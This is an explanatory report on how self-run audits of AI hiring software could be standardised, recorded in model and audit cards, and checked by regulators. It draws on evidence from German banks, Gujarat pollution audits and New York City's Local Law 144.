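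Separate measures for each use answer much of the objection, but hiring is itself a broad category. An employer with thousands of applicants for a few warehouse jobs mainly wants to avoid unsuitable candidates, whereas one looking for a rare specialist mainly wants to avoid missing a good one. A tool tuned for the first employer will score poorly on a measure designed for the second. The agency could divide hiring into narrower uses, but each would need its own test data and would have fewer products to compare. NIST concedes that even with great effort it could not address every application and setting individually.

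Automation can also push evaluators towards convenient substitutes for what they care about, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns. A computer can easily count how many women a hiring tool shortlists, but it can't easily judge whether a rejected applicant got an explanation she could understand and challenge. If an agency published only the shortlisting figures, developers would have a reason to neglect the explanations. The agency could require a small set of common measures for every hiring tool and let developers add tests for particular jobs, provided the register listed the two separately.

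## How can audit results be carried into model cards?

Once the hiring firm has run the agency's tests, it needs to put the results where an employer will look. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, suggested a document of one or two pages with nine sections, meant partly for comparing models. A standardised audit could fill some of these sections directly, but others require someone to think and write.

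| Section of the model card | What it contains | Could a standardised audit fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model | Mostly |
| Intended use | Purposes, users and uses that are out of scope | Partly; the firm has to work out the likely misuses |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Partly; the agency chooses the groups that everyone reports |
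| Metrics | Measures, cut-offs and treatment of uncertainty | Yes |
| Evaluation data | The test data, and the reasons for choosing it | Yes |
| Training data | As much as the developer can disclose | No; the audit covers only the finished product |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Yes |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | No |
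| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice to users | Only gaps in the standard test itself |

Results for combinations of groups are easy to leave out and can matter a lot. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors over discrimination against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

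The same problem can be hidden in hiring software. Suppose it shortlists 120 of 400 white men, 120 of 400 white women, 35 of 100 Black men and 15 of 100 Black women. Its impact ratio is 0.87 for women compared with men and 0.83 for Black applicants compared with white ones, so it passes the 80% rule of thumb on both comparisons. Yet Black women are half as likely as white men to be shortlisted. A model card with a row for each combination of race and sex would show this.

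The ethical section is harder to standardise. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to consider whether a model affects matters central to people's lives, who might be harmed, and how badly. A test can show that the hiring software shortlists fewer women, but not whether the firm consulted jobseekers or whether ranking them by computer was a good idea.

Caveats also depend on knowledge from outside the test. On their example card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues warn that the test photographs have no labels for race or skin type. They based this warning on a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial software for classifying faces makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women. The test results alone would have given no reason to mention skin type.

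### A card for the hiring software

Suppose the firm tests its product on the agency's 6,000 CVs, half of them from women, and the product shortlists the best fifth. An invented card might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | 4.2 |
| Intended use | Ranking applicants for warehouse jobs |
| Measure | Impact ratio: women's shortlisting rate divided by men's |
| Test set | The agency's 2028 set of 6,000 CVs; best fifth shortlisted |
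| Result | 0.82 (540 of 3,000 women and 660 of 3,000 men) |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.74 to 0.91 |
| Date of test | 14 March 2028 |
| Auditor | The developer |
| Known gaps | No results for disabled applicants; video interview tool not tested |

An employer can see from this card that the ratio is just above 0.80 but the interval extends well below it, so the product has not clearly met the rule of thumb. An employer recruiting managers can also see that the firm tested the product for a different job.

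Employers who shortlist a different share of applicants need a different figure. For digital cards, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a slider that lets readers change the cut-off and see the new results. To provide one, the agency would have to collect each CV's score as well as the final ratio.

Grabowicz and colleagues propose an AI card, which is a model card with prescribed fields that differ for each intended use. In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, Buckley and colleagues want the card to cover every input the model uses, such as experience and postcode, and how strongly each affects the results. The register would supply a common vocabulary, so that one developer's "postcode" and another's "home area" appear under the same name. Both people and computers should be able to read the card. A card for a product with 300 inputs may be hard to read, so the register would probably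 have to show most readers only the most influential ones.

### Who did the audit, and with what access?

The example card's entry for the auditor is true but uninformative. It doesn't show whether a separate team ran the tests with a month to spare or the engineer who built the product ran them the night before the deadline. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format that would distinguish these cases. It covers who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

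The fields on conflicts of interest and access are useful even when the audit is internal. The developer always has a conflict of interest, but it can be mild or severe. An employer would be right to trust the result less if the testers' bonuses depended on the launch date. The firm's testers may also have had limited access, such as two days and no chance to see the training data.

Staufer and colleagues checked how often auditors disclose such information. They scored each topic in 20 reports on advanced AI systems, written by developers and outside organisations between 2023 and 2025, as 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

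| Topic | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the auditors examined | 1.25 |
| How they examined it | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity: selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports gave any details about integrity, and those details were mostly about people hired to do the same tasks as the AI for comparison, not about the auditors. None of the reports stated what would make its results out of date.

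The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the audit, so an auditor who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, could get full marks for that topic. The scale is also crude, but the gap between 1.25 and 0.15 is too large for a few debatable scores to explain.

Existing rules would do little to close this gap. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Eight required or recommended disclosing information about the integrity of the process, and only two required or recommended it for the auditors' access and resources. An agency that copied its card from these documents would probably leave out the topics that auditors already neglect.

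### Helping readers interpret the results

A card with more fields takes longer to read, and the officials and recruiters who need it most are often short of time. The Evaluation Cards designed by Reuel and colleagues add explanatory information to published test results. Software checks whether someone else could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it can be compared with other results.

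Readers can choose between two views of the same record. The detailed view shows researchers which settings are missing, while the simpler one gives officials a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." For the hiring software, the simpler view might carry a warning that the developer ran the test itself and that the interval includes values below 0.80.

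Each score also has a label with up to five levels, from a family of related tests down to a particular measure on a particular part of one test. Developers often report a score on the easy part of a test under the name of the whole test, either deliberately or by mistake, and the label prevents this. For example, a firm could not advertise an impact ratio "on the agency's test" if it had used only the CVs for warehouse jobs.

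Reuel and colleagues avoid grades and pass marks and only make omissions visible. That may be enough to embarrass a large developer, but an employer who doesn't know why a missing setting matters could easily ignore the omission.

Their data also include a bad sign for internal audits. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside organisation reported results for the same model on the same test. The outside organisations filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the developers filled in none. But nobody had required the developers to report these settings, and an agency could refuse a card that left them blank.

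### Cards that software can check

A regulator with thousands of cards could not read them all carefully, so it would help if software could process them first. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) divides the information into separate cards for the whole product, each dataset and each model inside it. The entries are mostly numbers or yes-or-no answers. A program then applies the requirements of the EU AI Act as a series of if-then rules and predicts whether the product complies.

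The division suits how companies build AI products. The hiring firm may have bought its language model from one company and some of its training data from another, and those suppliers can describe them better than it can. Each supplier fills in its own card, and the hiring firm combines them with a card for the finished product. An earlier proposal, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), also separates cards for models from cards for data and links their fields to requirements in the draft Act.

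The automatic check could save time. Marino and colleagues cite an EU estimate that reviewing the documents for AI in a product's safety component would take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500. With their program, a firm could see at once whether a new dataset was likely to cause a legal problem.

But many of the Act's requirements don't fit a yes-or-no answer. For example, a firm that tested its hiring software against a lenient threshold could still answer yes. Marino and colleagues left it to later research to measure the accuracy of the program's predictions and find ways to verify the entries. Their rules also date from 2024, before the EU amended the Act. For now, such a program is better suited to finding missing answers than to deciding whether a product is legal.

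Developers can also automate card writing. Marino and colleagues suggest that software could copy test results into a card as soon as a test finishes. Red Hat's system cards, introduced in 2025, similarly come from the software pipeline, the automated steps that turn code into a finished product. A system card describes a whole product rather than a single model, so it better suits hiring software with several components. Automation prevents copying errors and makes results harder to forget, but a person still has to write the ethical section.

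### How complete are voluntary cards?

Most developers who voluntarily publish model cards leave out the sections that an audit would fill. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October 2022, only 32,111 of its 74,970 models had a card, although the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The cards often had no section on evaluation or limitations.

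| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all model cards. They identified sections and topics automatically, so they may have missed some results under unusual headings. Developers who reported results tended to give one overall figure, which can hide poor performance for a particular group.

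These cards are old by the standards of AI, and many were for hobbyists' experiments rather than products that affect people's lives. The more recent *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them, but only about 60% described out-of-scope uses and about 20% covered how to interpret the model's decisions. Much of the difference from the earlier study probably comes from which cards were chosen and what counted as an entry, so it is not strong evidence that cards have become six times better.

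A much larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), had less encouraging results. It used software to generate 97,940 AI bills of materials, which list a model's components and basic facts about it. The bills averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, but the fields that depend on the model card were only 19.5% complete.

Large companies don't always disclose more than small ones, even though they have more staff to write documentation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose in any document, not only in model cards. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies usually reported tests of their models, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them.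 No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data, which matters because a model trained on the test answers will get an inflated score.

The average had been 58 in 2024. It fell partly because the index changed its indicators and made several of them stricter, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reported the computing power and energy it used for training.

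### What would a mandate improve?

A mandated audit would probably fill many of the empty fields. The best evidence comes from the environmental impact section, the least popular on Hugging Face. Of the 639 cards with this section, 542 had text matching a template from one of two model-building tools, which calculated the emissions and wrote the entry automatically. Developers evidently reported emissions mainly when it took them no effort. If every maker of hiring software had to run the agency's test, and the agency's software wrote the result into the card, the results section would be filled in for the same reason.

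The transparency index suggests that asking for specific information also helps. In 2023 its researchers collected what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports in a set form, and the average rose to 58. Much of the rise came from new information, which companies published on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. But participation was voluntary, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's website. A legal duty to report would prevent developers from dropping out when they had something to hide.

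Mandatory fields are less likely to improve the prose in model cards. Developers of popular models often use the limitations section to protect themselves. Among the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production. Disclaimers can be useful, but an employer can't learn from them where the software fails.

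The hiring firm could fill in every field on its card and still mislead. It might write "performance may vary between applicants" in the field for known gaps, even though its engineers knew that the product ranks people over 55 too low. The agency could limit this by listing every group that matters and requiring either a result or the words "not tested" for each. The agency could also describe the limitations of its own test set once and print that description on every card. Neither measure would make the firm disclose a problem that the agency hadn't thought of.

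A complete card can also contain false figures. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the accuracy of a model card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought cards were unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, and recommended using them alongside other methods, such as third-party audits. Prescribing the measures and test data would make it harder for a firm to mislead by choosing a flattering test. But if the firm entered 0.92 instead of 0.82, someone would have to repeat the test or inspect the firm's records to find out.

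A neat, official model card might make a false figure more persuasive, so the tester's name should appear next to the figure rather than in a footnote.

Developers have some commercial reason to write better cards. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that their downloads rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, so lack of time is a poor excuse for leaving one blank, at least when the test results already exist. But the experiment compared only three weeks before and after the change, and people who download a free model may behave differently from employers who buy software.

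### What the public can see

Under the EU AI Act, much of the information that belongs on a good model card will be in confidential technical documentation that only authorities can request. Grabowicz and colleagues want to publish more of the audit results but would also keep some information private.

| Information about the hiring software | EU AI Act | Scheme of Grabowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
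| Intended use | Public | Public |
| Test results | The developer's own accuracy figures are public in the instructions; full reports are confidential | Standardised results are public |
| Influence of each input | No standard figures required | Public |
| Training data | Short public description of the data used; details are confidential | The developer keeps records for inspectors |
| Findings of an external audit | No external audit before sale | Only a summary is public |

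Some confidentiality is reasonable. A firm shouldn't have to publish real applicants' CVs to show how it tested its product. Buckley and colleagues would keep half of the agency's test data secret so that developers can't train their software on it. Publishing the influence of every input could help applicants game the software, for example by adding a phrase that it rewards. In the 2026 version of the scheme, each country's AI office would decide which results to publish.

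An impact ratio reveals almost nothing about how a product works, so there is little justification for hiding it. The card could also list the confidential documents behind each figure, with their dates and the authority that can see them. A journalist or trade union would then at least know what to ask the authority to check.

### When the model changes

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for updates with a system that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". By version 5, its developers had largely fixed the problem. A card for one version could therefore have badly misled readers about the other, for example by leading them to reject the much improved version 5.

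Hiring software can also get worse, and it may change every few weeks. If the firm releases an update every fortnight and audits its product once a year, only one of 26 versions has a test result. The card should name the version that the firm tested, and the register should warn employers when that version differs from the one on sale. Old cards should stay in the register, because an applicant rejected in May might need to know how the software performed then.

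A product's version number may not reflect important changes. If the hiring firm uses another company's language model, the supplier could update that model while the hiring product remains at version 4.2. The card therefore also needs to identify the underlying model. The shared identifiers that Buckley and colleagues propose would make such changes easier to spot.

The agency has to decide which changes require a new audit, since repeating the audit after every minor correction would be wasteful. Staufer and colleagues suggest that auditors state in advance what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial retraining, a new component or a new use. For the hiring software, the agency could require a new test at least once a year and whenever the firm retrains or replaces the model. It could also run the same few hundred CVs through each update and ask for a full test if the ranking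 changed noticeably. The firm could then keep its card after a cosmetic change to the interface, but not after replacing the language model.

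## How reliable are audits that developers run on themselves?

No country yet requires standardised self-audits of hiring software, so nobody knows how often the figures on the hiring firm's card would be wrong. The closest evidence comes from German banks, Indian factories and New York City's law on hiring tools. It suggests that results tend to be too favourable when the organisation being assessed produces them or picks and pays the person who does.

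### The case against self-audits

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) contains the most thorough criticism of internal audits. Raji had earlier led the work on SMACTR, the framework for internal audits, so the criticism comes from someone who sees some value in them.

Raji and colleagues' main concern about internal audits is conflict of interest. An employee whose findings would delay a profitable product has to report them to the people who want to sell it. They write that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its product plans. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

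Internal auditors can also miss harms even when nobody suppresses their findings. They mostly look for problems that worry regulators or customers, and the people a system harms are often neither. Policing software is sold to police forces, and hiring software is sold to employers, not to the applicants it rejects. Auditors may also prefer problems that are easy to measure. Critics have accused HireVue, Twitter and Facebook of concentrating on fairness while neglecting matters such as privacy, misinformation and whether the product works. Choosing candidates by lottery would give an impact ratio of about 1, so a good ratio doesn't show that hiring software can recognise a good candidate.

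Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, warn of "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to give false assurance about its product. They point out that a developer with enough fairness measures to choose from can nearly always find one that makes its system look fair. They also cite an experiment in which telling software developers to follow a code of ethics did not notably change what they did.

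An audit with correct results can still mislead if it tests the wrong thing. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method used by the ACLU, an American civil liberties group. Raji and colleagues note that this claim did not address the legal challenges over how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces.

One of the critics' examples is weaker than it looks because it concerns NIST, a public agency that wasn't selling any of the software it tested. Both papers point out that NIST tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and began measuring them only after outside researchers had published a study of such differences. NIST then found that the software's rate of misidentification for Asian and African American people could be as much as 100 times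 its rate for white men. An agency that designs a standard test for every developer could make the same kind of omission, and every developer's audit would then miss the same problem.

### Four ways to get a wrong result

The critics describe several different failures, and a standardised mandate would help with some much more than others.

| Failure | How it could happen at the hiring firm | What standardisation would do |
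|---|---|---|
| Not doing the audit | The firm describes its product as a document search tool | Little, unless the law defines clearly which products it covers |
| Choosing favourable conditions | The firm tests several batches of CVs and reports the best | A lot, if the agency fixes the test data and procedure |
| Misreporting | The firm measures 0.82 and files 0.92 | Nothing directly, but a false figure becomes easier to prove |
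| Honest blindness | Nobody thinks of testing applicants over 55 | Some good, but only for harms the agency has thought of |

The choice of test conditions can change an audit's result a great deal, even if every number is genuine. Suppose the product's true impact ratio is 0.75, and the firm tests it on batches of 300 women and 300 men. Chance will typically move the measured ratio up or down by about 11%. If the firm tests ten batches and publishes only the best result, it can expect to report about 0.89. A single prescribed run on the agency's 6,000 CVs would leave the firm no batches to choose from.

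A common test also makes lying riskier. If the firm files a result of 0.92 for its own customers' applicants and an inspector gets 0.82 for a different group, the firm can attribute the gap to differences between the applicants. If both used the same CVs and software version, the gap is much harder to explain.

However, a fixed test lets the firm cheat in a new way, by training its software on the test CVs. This can also happen by accident when test material ends up in a large training dataset. Hartmann and colleagues raise the broader problem that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). For example, a firm could improve its ratio for women, which the agency publishes, and ignore disabled applicants, for whom the agency has no figures.

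### German banks and their own risk models

Banks are the best evidence on what happens when firms calculate their own figures and can profit from the result. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, allowed large banks to use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank could hold less capital.

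Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used loan records from the German central bank to check these estimates. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted the new approach. Supervisors had to approve the models for each loan portfolio, so the banks moved their portfolios over gradually. This created a natural experiment in which two banks could lend to the same firm in the same year when only one bank's estimate already affected its capital requirement. Both banks were predicting the same event, so their estimates should have been about the same.

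Banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower where they affected how much capital the banks had to hold. If a bank with nothing to gain thought a firm had a 1% chance of default, a bank whose required capital depended on the estimate would typically have reported between 0.71% and 0.78%. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates for all the loans assessed with the banks' own models would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

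Bad luck or poor forecasting can't easily explain these underestimates. They were worst where banks had the most to gain from them, such as at banks short of capital. The banks also charged these borrowers interest rates similar to or higher than those on other loans, which suggests they knew about the risk their models had missed.

Behn and colleagues found that banks' underestimation of risk was particularly severe in loans issued after the reform. Banks didn't cut their risk estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new model-based approach. They say their paper is not about outright fraud. A bank has many reasonable ways to design a model, and can end up with one that understates its risk without anyone entering a false number.

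Supervisors had approved all of these models, banks had to validate them every year, and every bank was estimating the same precisely defined quantity. The situation would be roughly similar if an agency gave developers a common formula for the impact ratio but let them supply their own test data. The results were more distorted where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

The distortion was smaller for borrowers with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could have compared that rating with the bank's own estimate. Only 0.1% of the firms in the sample had such a rating, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Basel Committee's exercise with identical portfolios.

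The comparison with AI is closest when a developer has to estimate a figure, such as how well its product will perform at a new customer's company. A ratio measured on prescribed CVs comes from simple counting, which leaves far less room for optimistic judgement. The study is therefore stronger evidence against letting developers design their own tests than against letting them run tests designed by others.

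### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Having a firm pay an outsider to run its audit might not make the audit more reliable, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chooses and pays. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly selected half of the 473 factories in their sample.

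The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these visits.

At the factories that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading met the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit would usually have cost. Some auditors probably did not take all the readings.

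Under the new arrangement, false reports of this kind fell by 80%. Auditors who worked at both types of factory during the experiment reported more honestly at the factories that had not chosen them, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted better people. Factories under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut theirs the most.

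Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. But standardisation alone wasn't enough in Gujarat. Auditors already had to use a fixed report format and could lose their licence for inaccurate work, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row. False reporting was still widespread while the factories chose and paid the auditors.

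Raji and colleagues found similar problems in other industries. Drivers who can choose where to have their car inspected tend to choose lenient inspectors, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues argue that when a company picks the auditor and decides what the auditor may see, the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from an internal one.

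HireVue commissioned an outside audit of one of its candidate assessments, but the audit covered only the documentation. The auditors did not independently test the data or models, and HireVue controlled how the public heard about the results. An employer might well learn more from a self-run test on the agency's CVs than from an outside audit of this kind.

### Who complies with New York City's law?

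New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes the audit's calculation and requires an independent auditor, but employers commission the audits and decide whether the law applies to them.

The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring. Groves (2024) knew of no product on the market that fully replaces that judgement, so coverage depends largely on how an employer interprets "substantially assist". Her report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, is titled *Code & conduct* and draws on interviews with auditors and other experts. One interviewee said that heavy lobbying by large employment companies had narrowed the law's scope. An employer can now avoid an audit by deciding that its recruiters treat the software's ranking as only one factor among several.

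Few employers have published audits. Wright and colleagues studied 391 employers in 2024 and found 13 different audit reports, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has decided the law doesn't cover it. Gerchick and colleagues then spent hundreds of hours on their own search, and by November 2024 they had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

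Published audits may be unusually favourable. In the 13 reports from the first study, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Perhaps the software is mostly fair by this measure, but an employer with a poor result also has a strong reason to decide that it doesn't need to publish its audit. The later study found more problems, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of its 116 audits. The two percentages are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, one for each group.

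Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, has been weak, although the law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city's own department had found few. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out audits under the law and would gain business from stricter enforcement. Even so, the difference suggests that a regulator can miss most problems when it checks companies.

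### How a fixed formula can still mislead

The New York audits are also poor, for reasons that a standardised mandate could partly avoid. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Three quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined used data from real applicants, and 16% used test data. They could not identify the source for the remaining 9%. One audit used a random number generator to score invented applicants. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Both audits could satisfy the formula, but neither provides useful information about how the software treats people.

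Real data can mislead too, because auditors may pool applicants for different jobs and even different employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring the difference between the ratio for one job and the ratio for all jobs together. An invented example shows how large that difference can be:

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
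|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 180 of 300 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 15 of 100 (15%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 195 of 400 (49%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 1.39 |

The software disadvantages women in both jobs, but the pooled figure suggests that it favours them. This happens because most of the women applied for the job that was easier to get. An auditor who published only the pooled figure would have followed the formula but misled readers about whom the software disadvantages.

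Missing information adds to the uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation. Suppose the software selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.80, and nobody recorded the sex of another 50 applicants. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.53 if the software rejected them all and 1.20 if it selected them all.

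Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits contain clear mistakes. In a few, the selection rate in a table doesn't match the applicant numbers beside it. The city's ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio that did. Auditors had interpreted the definition differently, for instance disagreeing about which groups could serve as the comparison.

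Companies advertised the results despite these gaps. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic details were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor that a tool had failed. This is fairly close to what Hartmann and colleagues mean by audit washing, and these audits were done by outside auditors.

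Groves found that the law had given auditors a standard test, and auditors told her that it had prompted some companies to adopt wider responsible AI practices. But she concludes that it "resoundingly failed" to create a strong system of outside auditing that made hiring fairer. Part of the reason is that an employer can publish a very poor ratio and legally keep using the software.

A common set of CVs that recorded every applicant's sex and ethnicity would avoid many of these problems. The agency would still have to make sure that developers took part, and New York's experience suggests that this may be the harder task.

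### What developers of AI models leave out

Evidence about the tests that AI companies run on their own models mostly concerns what the companies leave out. Reuel and colleagues found missing test settings, and the 2025 transparency index recorded poor disclosure of overlap between training and test data.

A company can omit details without cheating. It might leave out its settings because nobody asked for them, and it may not know exactly what its training data contains. But without those details, a reader can't tell whether a score came from the only run or the best of 20, or whether the model had already seen the answers. A prescribed test with compulsory settings would remove much of the doubt about the number of runs, if the developer reported honestly. Prior exposure to the answers is harder to rule out because the developer controls the training data and may have collected it long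 before the test.

*Can AI be Auditable?* reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. This distrust is not in itself evidence that the audits are wrong. Publishing a standard figure would at least give outsiders something to check.

### What only insiders can find

Few of the critics want to abolish internal audits. Raji and colleagues write that they do not mean to "deprecate the value of internal audits" and that they object to relying on them alone. Hartmann and colleagues see merit in the arguments from access and responsibility, and add that developers can correct a fault at any stage of development.

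Some faults are very hard to find from outside. Suppose the hiring firm trained its model on managers' ratings of past employees, and one large customer's managers had consistently given low ratings to staff who returned from parental leave. An engineer who looked at the training data might notice this in an afternoon. An outsider who could only submit CVs would have to suspect the problem and then design a test for it.

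The critics' own examples partly support this reply. Facebook's researchers reportedly identified the company's problems with bias and misinformation, but the company suppressed their warnings. In such a case, a good audit fails because the company doesn't report the results. Requiring developers to file every result would address that failure more directly than bringing in a new auditor with less access.

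Outsiders can still find serious faults with very little access. In the best-known example, a 2018 study of commercial software for classifying faces, researchers could only submit photographs and see the results, much as a customer would. Several companies' products worked better for Black women afterwards. The companies had far more information and could have run the same test at any time, but they had apparently either not thought of it or not considered it important enough to act on.

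Outside researchers may lack the technical skill or time for a thorough investigation, and they could choose the measures that make a product look worst. Hartmann and colleagues think this second risk is smaller than the risk that developers choose the measures that make it look best, because other researchers can quickly check a published accusation. But they can do so only if they can use the system too, and the makers of hiring software have no general duty to let them.

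Hartmann and colleagues are also more sceptical of fixed standards than Grabowicz and colleagues. They share Manheim and colleagues' worry that standards lag behind new technology, and argue that companies learn to satisfy rigid tests without changing what the tests were meant to improve. Their example is Wirecard, a German payments company that passed several audits before journalists exposed it as a fraud. Unlike the auditors, who had a set procedure, the journalists could investigate whatever looked suspicious.

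A standard test and a free investigation tend to catch different problems, so a regulator has little reason to choose only one. Testing the hiring software on the agency's CVs would show whether it shortlists fewer women, and would give the firm little room to choose a flattering answer. The test would be much less likely to reveal the problem with parental leave. Finding that would probably depend on somebody at the firm looking at the training data and being willing to report the problem.

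## How could a regulator check thousands of self-run audits?

A regulator can't repeat every audit that developers run on themselves. It only needs to check often enough, and fine heavily enough, that a firm expects to lose money by cheating.

### When does cheating stop paying?

A firm that cares only about money will cheat if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a register holds 10,000 systems, the authority can inspect 200 of them a year, and a firm saves €50,000 by inventing its results instead of running the audit. If the authority picks the 200 at random and an inspection always exposes fraud, a firm that cheats on one system has a 2% chance of getting caught. The fine then has to be at least €50,000 ÷ 0.02, or €2.5 million, to remove the financial incentive to cheat.

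An authority with so few inspectors will be tempted to send them to the systems with the worst reported results. For example, it might use 150 inspections on the 500 systems with the worst results and the other 50 on the remaining 9,500.

| Inspection plan | Chance of a visit | Break-even fine |
|---|---|---|
| Random: 200 of 10,000 systems | 2% | €2.5 million |
| Targeted: a developer that reports one of the 500 worst results | 30% | About €170,000 |
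| Targeted: a developer that reports a clean result | 0.53% | €9.5 million |

Targeting is a good way to find faulty systems, but it gives a firm with a poor product a strong reason to lie. If 40% of the 500 worst-looking systems had a serious fault, and 2% of the others did (invented figures), the targeted plan would find about 61 faulty systems and the random plan about 8. Nearly all of those 61 would belong to developers who had reported their own poor results. If the hiring firm measures an impact ratio of 0.67 and reports it, it has a 30% chance of a visit. If it reports 0.92 instead, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

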